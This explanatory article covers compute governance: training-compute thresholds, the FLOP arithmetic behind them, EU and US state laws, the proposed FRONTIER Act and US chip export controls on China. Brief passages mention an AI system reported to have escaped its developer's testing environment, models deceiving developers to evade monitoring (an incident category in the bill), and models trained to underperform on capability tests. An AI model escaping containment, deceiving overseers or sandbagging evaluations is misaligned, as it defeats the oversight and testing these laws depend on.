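# Compute governance: the different policies the name covers, and who supports which

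## One name for several kinds of rule

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, which the field calls "compute". Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, so a government that can track or withhold these chips gains some influence over who builds such models and on what terms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

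Common definitions of compute governance cover several kinds of policy. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe compute as a means of pursuing AI policy goals, including limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other states. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, defines the term more narrowly, as control over access to hardware. Yet one of its examples is a duty to report large training runs, which doesn't restrict anyone's access. Someone can favour that duty and oppose every restriction on who may buy chips, so it is hard to tell which laws a person would vote for just from their support for compute governance.

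### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train a language model by running text through it in small pieces (tokens, each a word or part of a word), comparing its predictions with the real text, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Running the finished model, such as to answer a question, is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but many answers together take a lot. The fullest statement of the case for compute governance is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They judge that most AI compute goes to inference, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its own workload.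 Rules on chips affect both training and inference, but rules on training runs don't cover inference.

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, while a training run is measured by its total number of operations, and the two are easy to confuse. The US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold at a total of 10^26 FLOP. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach that total in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

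Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors built to do enormous numbers of these operations at once and to exchange results quickly, so that thousands of them can work as a single machine. Their computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, though newer chips now outsell it. Most frontier developers rent the chips they train and run their models on from cloud providers, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Because one company often trains a model on chips that another owns, lawmakers have to choose which of the two a rule should apply to.

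### How large 10^26 operations is

The total compute for a training run is commonly estimated either from the model or from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines to the AI Act.

The estimate from the model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, explain the six. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again, or four. For a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion), each token therefore costs 6 × 10^12 operations, and dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, or 17 trillion.

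The size of a training run depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so seventeen trillion tokens does not by itself make a run large. One small model in the Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it had only 600 million parameters, and its training took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, less than a seven-hundredth of 10^26. Some models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these P should include only the active parameters. The rule also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

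The estimate from the machines is

C = N × L × H × U

with N chips running for L seconds, each with a peak speed of H operations a second, of which the run achieves a fraction U. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, close to 10^15. No training run gets near the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another; Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60%. At 40% a chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is about 2.9 million chip-days: some 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days.

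Running 29,000 H100s would take an industrial site with its own power supply, but they are a very small share of the world's stock. Sastry and colleagues put an eight-chip H100 system at 10.2 kilowatts, so 29,000 chips would draw about 37 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s worldwide in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and 29,000 is about one in every 500 of those.

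The two estimates also rely on information held by different parties. The developer knows the parameter and token counts and may treat them as trade secrets. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. Erben and colleagues recommend the machine-based method to regulators partly for this reason. They report that the two methods usually agree, differing by at most a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. The European Commission accepts either method, within a 30% margin of error.

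Neither formula specifies which operations a law should count, so two people counting in good faith could disagree about whether a project crosses a threshold. The Commission includes the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards, but excludes safety testing and failed experiments.

### Why compute, and what for

Sastry and colleagues begin their case with the importance of compute. The compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and developers paid for it because performance improved fairly predictably as they spent more. Growth has continued at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

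AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, so compute's importance alone would not single it out. The rest of the argument is that four properties make compute easier to govern than any of these.

- **Detectable.** Large training runs need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. A satellite can spot many such sites, though an owner could hide one underground, and a picture of a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing.
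- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. An algorithm, once published, can spread at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Nobody has a comparable measure for talent.
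- **Concentrated in supply.** One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and according to Stanford HAI nearly all the computing power behind notable models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan.

Sastry and colleagues then name three things a government could do with this. *Visibility* is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. To improve it, they suggest reporting requirements, an international register of chips, and privacy-preserving ways to monitor workloads. *Allocation* is changing who has compute. *Enforcement* is preventing or responding to rule violations, for instance by cutting off a customer's cloud access or building limits into the chips. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a regulator that withholds chips from a rule-breaker is using allocation to enforce.

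Allocation, the widest of the three, covers export bans against a rival, subsidised computing for universities and poorer countries, and a government reserve that would buy up advanced chips and release them gradually to slow the whole field. People who want more chips for public research can therefore cite the same paper as people who want fewer chips for everyone.

### Five instruments

Five instruments recur in laws and proposals. They differ in almost every respect that matters to the people who would have to obey them.

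| Instrument | What it acts on | Whom it binds | What it makes them do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | A training run above a set total of operations | The AI developer | Tell the government about the run; some laws add testing and risk assessment | Lawmakers or a regulator set the line; the developer still decides whether to train |
| Export controls | Chips, and the machines that make them, on their way abroad | Makers, sellers and resellers | Obtain a licence before the goods leave, or keep them at home | The exporting state; in the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
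| Cloud know-your-customer (KYC) rules | The rental of computing power | The cloud provider | Establish who the customer is; in some versions, report large jobs | The government sets the duty; the provider checks the customer |
| Location verification | A chip after its sale | The chip's owner, and any maker or seller who must supply the means of checking | Show that the chip is where its owner says it is | The government that attaches the condition |
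| On-chip licensing | The working of the chip itself | The chipmaker, who must build in the lock, and everyone who runs the chip | Keep a valid, cryptographically signed permission, or lose some or all of the chip's performance | Whoever issues and renews the permission |

The policies differ most in the last column. Under a reporting duty alone, the state receives information and the developer carries on. An export licence lets the state decide once, at the border. On-chip licensing lets it keep deciding for as long as the chip lasts. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, a regulator periodically renews the permission, the chip's producer administers it, and a chip with an expired licence slows down or stops.

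The policies that apply to the run of 29,000 chips for 100 days depend on who carries it out. If an American developer does it in the US on its own machines, a US reporting threshold applies. Export controls do not apply because nothing leaves the country, and KYC rules do not apply because nobody is renting. If a company in a country under export controls rents the same chips in a data centre abroad, no chip enters the restricted country, and only the cloud provider is in a position to notice. Closing this gap was one of the original reasons for proposing KYC rules. If smugglers bring the chips into the restricted country, the paperwork for the original sale may look normal, and location checks are meant to catch this. On-chip licensing could reach all of these runs, including the lawful one in the US, which explains both its support and much of the opposition to it.

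The four properties make all five instruments in the table more practicable than similar rules about data or algorithms would be, so they do not help anyone choose among them. For example, because chips are excludable, a government could keep them from somebody, but this does not settle whom it should exclude, or whether it should exclude anyone. To favor a particular instrument, a supporter also needs a view about where the danger lies (a careless developer at home, a rival state, an anonymous customer) and about whom to trust with the decision, and people disagree on both. Heim and colleagues write that governments need not always use compute as a tool of governance just because they can, and they warn that the same tool can entrench authoritarian regimes.

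The policies also differ in the technology they need and how soon it could be ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms from an engineer's perspective, finds that laws with thresholds rely on developers to report their own figures honestly, and that export controls depend on tracking chips after sale but provide no way to do so. Ansari rates KYC checks as achievable in the near term. Chips that meter their own use still need research, and the survey cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years for development and another four years before enough of them are in service.

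Some of the instruments compete. Today's export controls shut out whole countries, but Sastry and colleagues suggest that licences built into chips might allow narrower controls that stop only particular uses. They also report the worry that export controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If so, export controls are weakening the concentration of the supply chain, which the other instruments depend on, and someone could oppose them because they want compute to stay governable.

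### Agreement on a name and agreement on a rule

Two people have *nominal agreement* when they accept the same label or slogan but not the same policy. They have *substantive agreement* when they accept the same policy, even if their reasons differ.

The second definition deliberately leaves out reasons, and Sunstein (1994) shows why that is sensible. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein asked how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. A large part of the answer was the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest explanation for it, without settling the deeper principles. For example, three people can support the same statute protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant may turn out to contain a medicine.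 Sunstein thought such agreements were common in law, and valuable because they let people live together without attacking one another's deepest commitments.

A reporting threshold could win support in the same way. One legislator might fear that AI will escape human control, another might want the defence ministry to know what private firms are building, and a third might want a paper trail in case a product injures someone. If they all vote for the same duty on the same developers, their agreement is real even though their motives differ.

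Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave an agency to decide what that means. Nominal agreement on compute governance is similar, but it can commit people to even less. Agreeing that murder is wrong at least rules something out, while people can support "governing compute" whether they want to distribute chips or restrict access to them.

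Substantive agreement comes in degrees. Two supporters of a reporting threshold may agree on the instrument but disagree about whom it should bind, with one wanting it set at 10^25 operations and the other at 10^26. The lower threshold would cover runs a tenth the size, about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. Sastry and colleagues share more than a slogan, since all nineteen signed a paper arguing that compute can play an important part in governing AI. But they say their views "vary significantly" on which of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable, if any.

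## The case for reporting above a line of training compute

A reporting duty is the least restrictive of the five instruments. Its supporters argue that officials know little about which companies are training very large models, what those models can do and how well the companies protect them. They want the government to learn this before it decides on anything stronger, and they use training compute to decide which companies must report.

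### Why start from a number of operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, concede that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, lower error generally brings more capability, and more capability generally brings more risk, but each of these links is loose. Other researchers doubt that compute is even a crude proxy for risk.

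Heim and Koessler conclude that the stricter a duty is, the better the measure that triggers it should be. A crude measure can justify inexpensive, preliminary duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. An order to change or withhold a model needs better evidence, which the tests can supply.

Suppose two companies each finish a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations. One model can talk a novice through making a pathogen, while the other can do little beyond writing passable marketing copy. Under this scheme, both companies report and run tests, but only the company with the dangerous model has to add safeguards. Heim and Koessler would also let a regulator require a few precautions before the test results come in, provided the company may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

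*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, gives several reasons not to rely only on tests for dangerous abilities, even though testing is more direct than measuring compute. Evaluators have no standard method, so two competent teams can reach different results. A test can reveal an ability but can hardly prove that a model lacks one, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. The developer also gets the results only after paying for the training, whereas it plans its compute in advance and so can know before a run begins whether the law will apply. The article therefore recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and then testing the models it catches.

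Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess its systemic risks, even though its size alone doesn't show that it is harmful. Heim and Koessler also cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which assesses a contaminant thoroughly only if its concentration exceeds a set level.

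A high line is easy to administer because it exempts most developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an hourly price they call optimistic. At that price, no university department will cross the line by accident. A much lower line would cover far more models. LawAI's article counts only two models above 10^23 operations in 2017 but more than 200 by the time it was written, and under a line at 10^23 an official would have to read a file on each. Even a high line becomes cheaper to cross over time, because the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. That is one reason to combine compute with a test of revenue or spending, as several newer laws do.

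Supporters disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and leave out fine-tuning and other later improvements. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they worried about the paperwork if every company that adapted a model had to measure its compute again. They accept that later improvements can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but they want the tests to detect this instead of the threshold. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count fine-tuning, as in the EU's AI Act and the main bill now before the US House of Representatives.

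### From an executive order to state laws

The United States had the first working threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any current or planned training run above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and what they had found by red-teaming (attacking their own model to expose its flaws). The order was aimed at future models, since no known model had reached 10^26 operations at that point. LawAI's article puts that figure at roughly five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

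For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the order lowered the line to 10^23, because even a small specialised model can be dangerous. LawAI's article gives the example of a drug-discovery model designed to avoid poisonous molecules. When researchers reversed that aim, the model proposed tens of thousands of poisons in less than six hours. The lower line would have been harder to enforce than the main one, since an outsider can't easily check how much of a mixed data set is biological.

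The order also required anyone who had a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, to report it. Heim and Koessler point out that this is a different kind of threshold. It applies to possession of the machines, which can run finished models as well as train new ones.

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed a rule to turn these one-off demands into regular reports. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, and supporters of reporting have since focused on statutes.

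The European Union already had one in the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider may argue that a model above the line poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers who breach them since August 2026. These duties go well past reporting, but they mostly fit Heim and Koessler's scheme, because what a provider must do to reduce a risk depends on what its assessment finds.

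California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed lighter duties. A developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks.

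New York similarly softened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act drops that ban and closely follows California's law, with the same 10^26 line and $500 million revenue test, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

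Illinois legislators then passed their own frontier-model bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists it among the events of an unusually active few weeks for AI safety policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with foreign rules and finds agreement on the broad outline of such laws but not on definitions or scope. It warns that such differences have often held up legislation before.

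### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want one federal standard to replace the state laws. They began with a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft put all developers with revenue above $500 million in a single upper tier, gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI called the draft the best federal design so far but opposed passing it unchanged. It wanted the draft to override less state law and to make federal powers somewhat stronger.

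On 23 July the two representatives introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties then depend on its financial tier, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

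Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report includes the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and any risk assessments the developer has made under its own framework. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

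A "large" frontier developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must register with the department before it develops or operates a frontier model, publish and follow a risk framework, and submit a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed its framework.

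The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Such a developer must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, which reports at least every six months. The yearly audit only checks whether a company keeps its promises, so a company can pass by promising little. The verification organisation must judge whether the promises are good enough, and the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure, and the bill leaves the methods to the organisations and the officials who license them.

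The strongest power in the bill applies to all three tiers. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This roughly means a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a provisional order without warning, based on a preliminary determination, for at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, but no court may review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. Fines run up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for ten years.

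This goes far beyond reporting, but it still uses the compute threshold as a filter. Crossing 10^26 only makes a developer eligible for an order, and the Secretary needs evidence about the particular model before issuing one.

The bill differs from its intellectual sources on how the threshold should change. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review the thresholds every two years but may only raise them. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise or lower a threshold. Evidence that models above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it, and so would chips cheap enough for small companies to cross it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they get the same capability from less compute. LawAI's article cites research that estimates this gain is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the bill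 passed would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, well below the threshold, and only a new act of Congress could lower the threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is aimed at. States would keep their general laws and their rules on people who use AI, and state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers who break the federal duties. The ban covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but it no longer expires after three years. Together with the emergency orders, these changes partly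 meet LawAI's requests.

The sponsors give different reasons for supporting the bill in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, points to an AI system that broke out of its developer's testing environment that week, and argues that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, likes the spending test because it spares smaller companies red tape. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation a four-alarm fire and the bill an imperfect first step. Their agreement is substantive in the sense of the previous section, since they all sponsor the same text.

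The text may change. A month later, Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

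### The same number with a heavier duty

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also chose 10^26 operations. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to release a system above the line without complying with the programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for permanent oversight, including nationalisation, in case an AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arise. The bill has no revenue or spending test, so a small company above the line would have the same duties as the largest.

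The senators' bill does not clearly violate Heim and Koessler's principle. It uses compute to pick out systems for testing, as Heim and Koessler recommend. But it would also keep every covered system off the market until its developer had complied, including systems that turned out to be harmless, which is a heavy and fairly definite consequence to base on a crude measure. People who agree about how well compute predicts danger could still disagree about whether the delay is justified, because some think one bad release could be irreversible and others expect most models above the line to be safe.

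Other proposals have gone further. LawAI's article describes a 2024 bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require developers of the highest-compute models to get a permit before training or deploying them. It also mentions schemes with a second, higher threshold above which almost nobody could train a model.

### One developer under six rules

A hypothetical developer has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $600 million on AI development over the past three years. At Heim and Koessler's rate, the chips for the final training run would account for about $140 million of that. The developer had $200 million in revenue last year and offers the model in California, New York and the European Union.

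| Rule | Status | What this developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Nothing now. Under the order it had to notify the government of the run and report its red-teaming results and its security for the weights |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
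| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a report at release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a report at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Publish a report at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey any emergency order |
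| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Bill in the Senate | Comply with the Energy Department's testing programme before release; hand over code, data and weights on request |

Five of the six rules set the same compute threshold, and the developer exceeds it by a factor of two, but its duties range from publishing a web page at release to satisfying a federal testing programme before it can sell anything. The EU, whose threshold is ten times lower, imposes the heaviest duties now in force.

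The rules also differ in when a developer must tell the government about a model. The executive order required companies to report a training run while they were still planning it. Under the FRONTIER Act, this developer would not have to tell the federal government about its model until release, unless something went wrong first. It also would not have to write a risk framework, so its release report might contain no risk assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could halt its work in an emergency but would have no auditor's report or quarterly summary to go on. For developers of this size, the bill lets the government act without much of the information that supporters of reporting want it to have first.

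Small changes in the company's accounts would move it between tiers. Another $400 million of spending within the 36 months would make it a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act but would not change its tier in California or New York. A laboratory that had raised and spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier under all three, because each has a revenue test.

If the developer's revenue last year had been $600 million instead of $200 million, California would already require it to publish a risk framework and follow it. The FRONTIER Act would override that requirement and, because the developer still spends less than $1 billion, would not replace it with a federal one.

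## The case for denying advanced chips to rivals

Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, whereas a reporting duty leaves developers free to train whatever they can afford. Since 2022 the United States has aimed these controls mainly at China. People who agree on little else about AI support the policy. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, described AI as a race the country must not lose. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development at home. But she said that, whatever people think of AI regulation, she had not met one American who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. Both statements are in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Scott and Warren support the same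 three chip bills.

### Two reasons to want a lead

One reason to deny rivals advanced chips is military and economic advantage. When BIS issued the first broad controls in October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and run mass surveillance. The economic argument is that a country with more chips can train better models and run more copies of them, for its own companies and for paying customers abroad. On this view a lead is worth having for its own sake. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

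The other reason to deny rivals advanced chips is to gain time for safety research. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives both reasons in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, but adds that they could use part of their lead to learn to inspect the inner workings of AI models before building much more powerful ones. He thought well-enforced chip controls could provide a lead of one or two years, which might decide whether the inspection methods were ready in time.

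People with these two motives can support the same control but disagree about how to use any lead it produces. If American developers are twelve months ahead, someone who wants advantage will urge them to keep going, while someone who wants time for safety work will urge them to pause for part of the year, which shrinks the lead. Pausing also requires a way to make the leading companies wait, because American developers compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, and a company that pauses may lose customers to an American rival. If no company pauses, denying chips to China may still keep them from a careless developer, but it provides no extra time for safety work.

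How long a lead does a shortage of chips produce? A simple model gives a rough idea. If a rival has only 1/k of the leader's compute, and the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year, the rival reaches any given level later by

lag = ln k / ln g years.

A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute (k = 5) lags by about 16 months if compute grows 3.3 times a year, the rate in Stanford HAI's report. This assumes that only compute matters. If better algorithms also double the value of each operation every nine months, and both countries get them at once, effective compute grows about 8.3 times a year and the lag falls to about nine months. Faster shared progress in algorithms shortens the lead even if the shortage of chips stays the same. Supporters who want time for safety work therefore have a strong interest in keeping algorithms and model weights secret, as well as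 in restricting chips.

### How a chip gets caught

The main American limit is on a chip's total processing performance, which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers but gets the same score, because the speed is multiplied by 8 instead of 16. Without the multiplication, a seller could change a chip's apparent speed by quoting it at a different precision.

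A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. BIS set this threshold just below the score of the A100, Nvidia's best data-centre chip for most of 2022.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations a second at 16 bits | Score | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | about 5,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | Licence needed since 2022 |
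| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | about 36,000 | BIS presumes it will refuse a licence |

The A800 and H800 were at first exempt from the 2022 rule because its second condition limited it to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the processors nearly unchanged, cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the chips in China. BIS dropped that condition a year later.

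Buyers could also get around the limit by wiring together several smaller chips that each scored below it. In the 2023 rule, BIS therefore added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip needs a licence if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. Lighter controls apply to chips of moderate density that score at least 2,400, and to chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. It scores 148 × 16 = 2,368 and has an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

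At equal efficiency, the run of 10^26 operations that takes 29,000 H100s a hundred days would take about 194,000 H20s. A rich company could still do it, but would spend several times as much on chips and electricity. The H20 is much less of a handicap for inference, because a model writing an answer spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. The score doesn't include memory, so the limit restricted training far more than use.

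### From a fixed line to a sliding one

The rules of October 2022 covered chip-making equipment as well as chips. American companies needed a licence to supply Chinese factories making advanced chips, and American citizens needed one to help those factories. Most of the world's chip-making equipment comes from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, to the US controls.

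In its last week, in January 2025, President Biden's administration extended the system to nearly the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost nothing. Most other countries had a quota of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s each, though approved companies could go beyond it. The aim was partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and partly to keep the largest data centres under friendly control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It called the rule burdensome and bad for relations with the countries under quota.

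The Trump administration tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because of its memory and its links to other chips. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has a processing performance score nearly seven times the H20's, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

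BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. It now considers licence applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and read their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within these limits, but Blackwell chips do not. For each product, the seller may send China at most half as much computing power as it supplies to American customers. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the Taiwanese-made chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The charge does not limit what the buyer can do with the chips, so it addresses neither of the two reasons for denial.

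The H200 decision brought back the approach Sullivan had rejected in 2022. A fixed limit gets stricter as technology improves. A limit of 4,800 was just under the score of the best chip of early 2022, but it is less than a seventh of a B200's score. A sliding limit keeps the rival a generation or so behind and lets it improve at the same pace. Trump seems to prefer a sliding limit. He said rivals should not get America's most advanced AI chips, according to IANS's *Trump backs Nvidia chief, vows to protect US chips* (2026). A day later he suggested he was not against selling Blackwell to China once newer products had made it "somewhat obsolete", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*.

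### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties want to take some of these decisions away from the president. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made the first attempt with the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or another country of concern. It would have had little effect once American buyers had all the chips they wanted. The bill appealed to people who worried about a shortage at home, whatever they thought about China. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it that December after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support.

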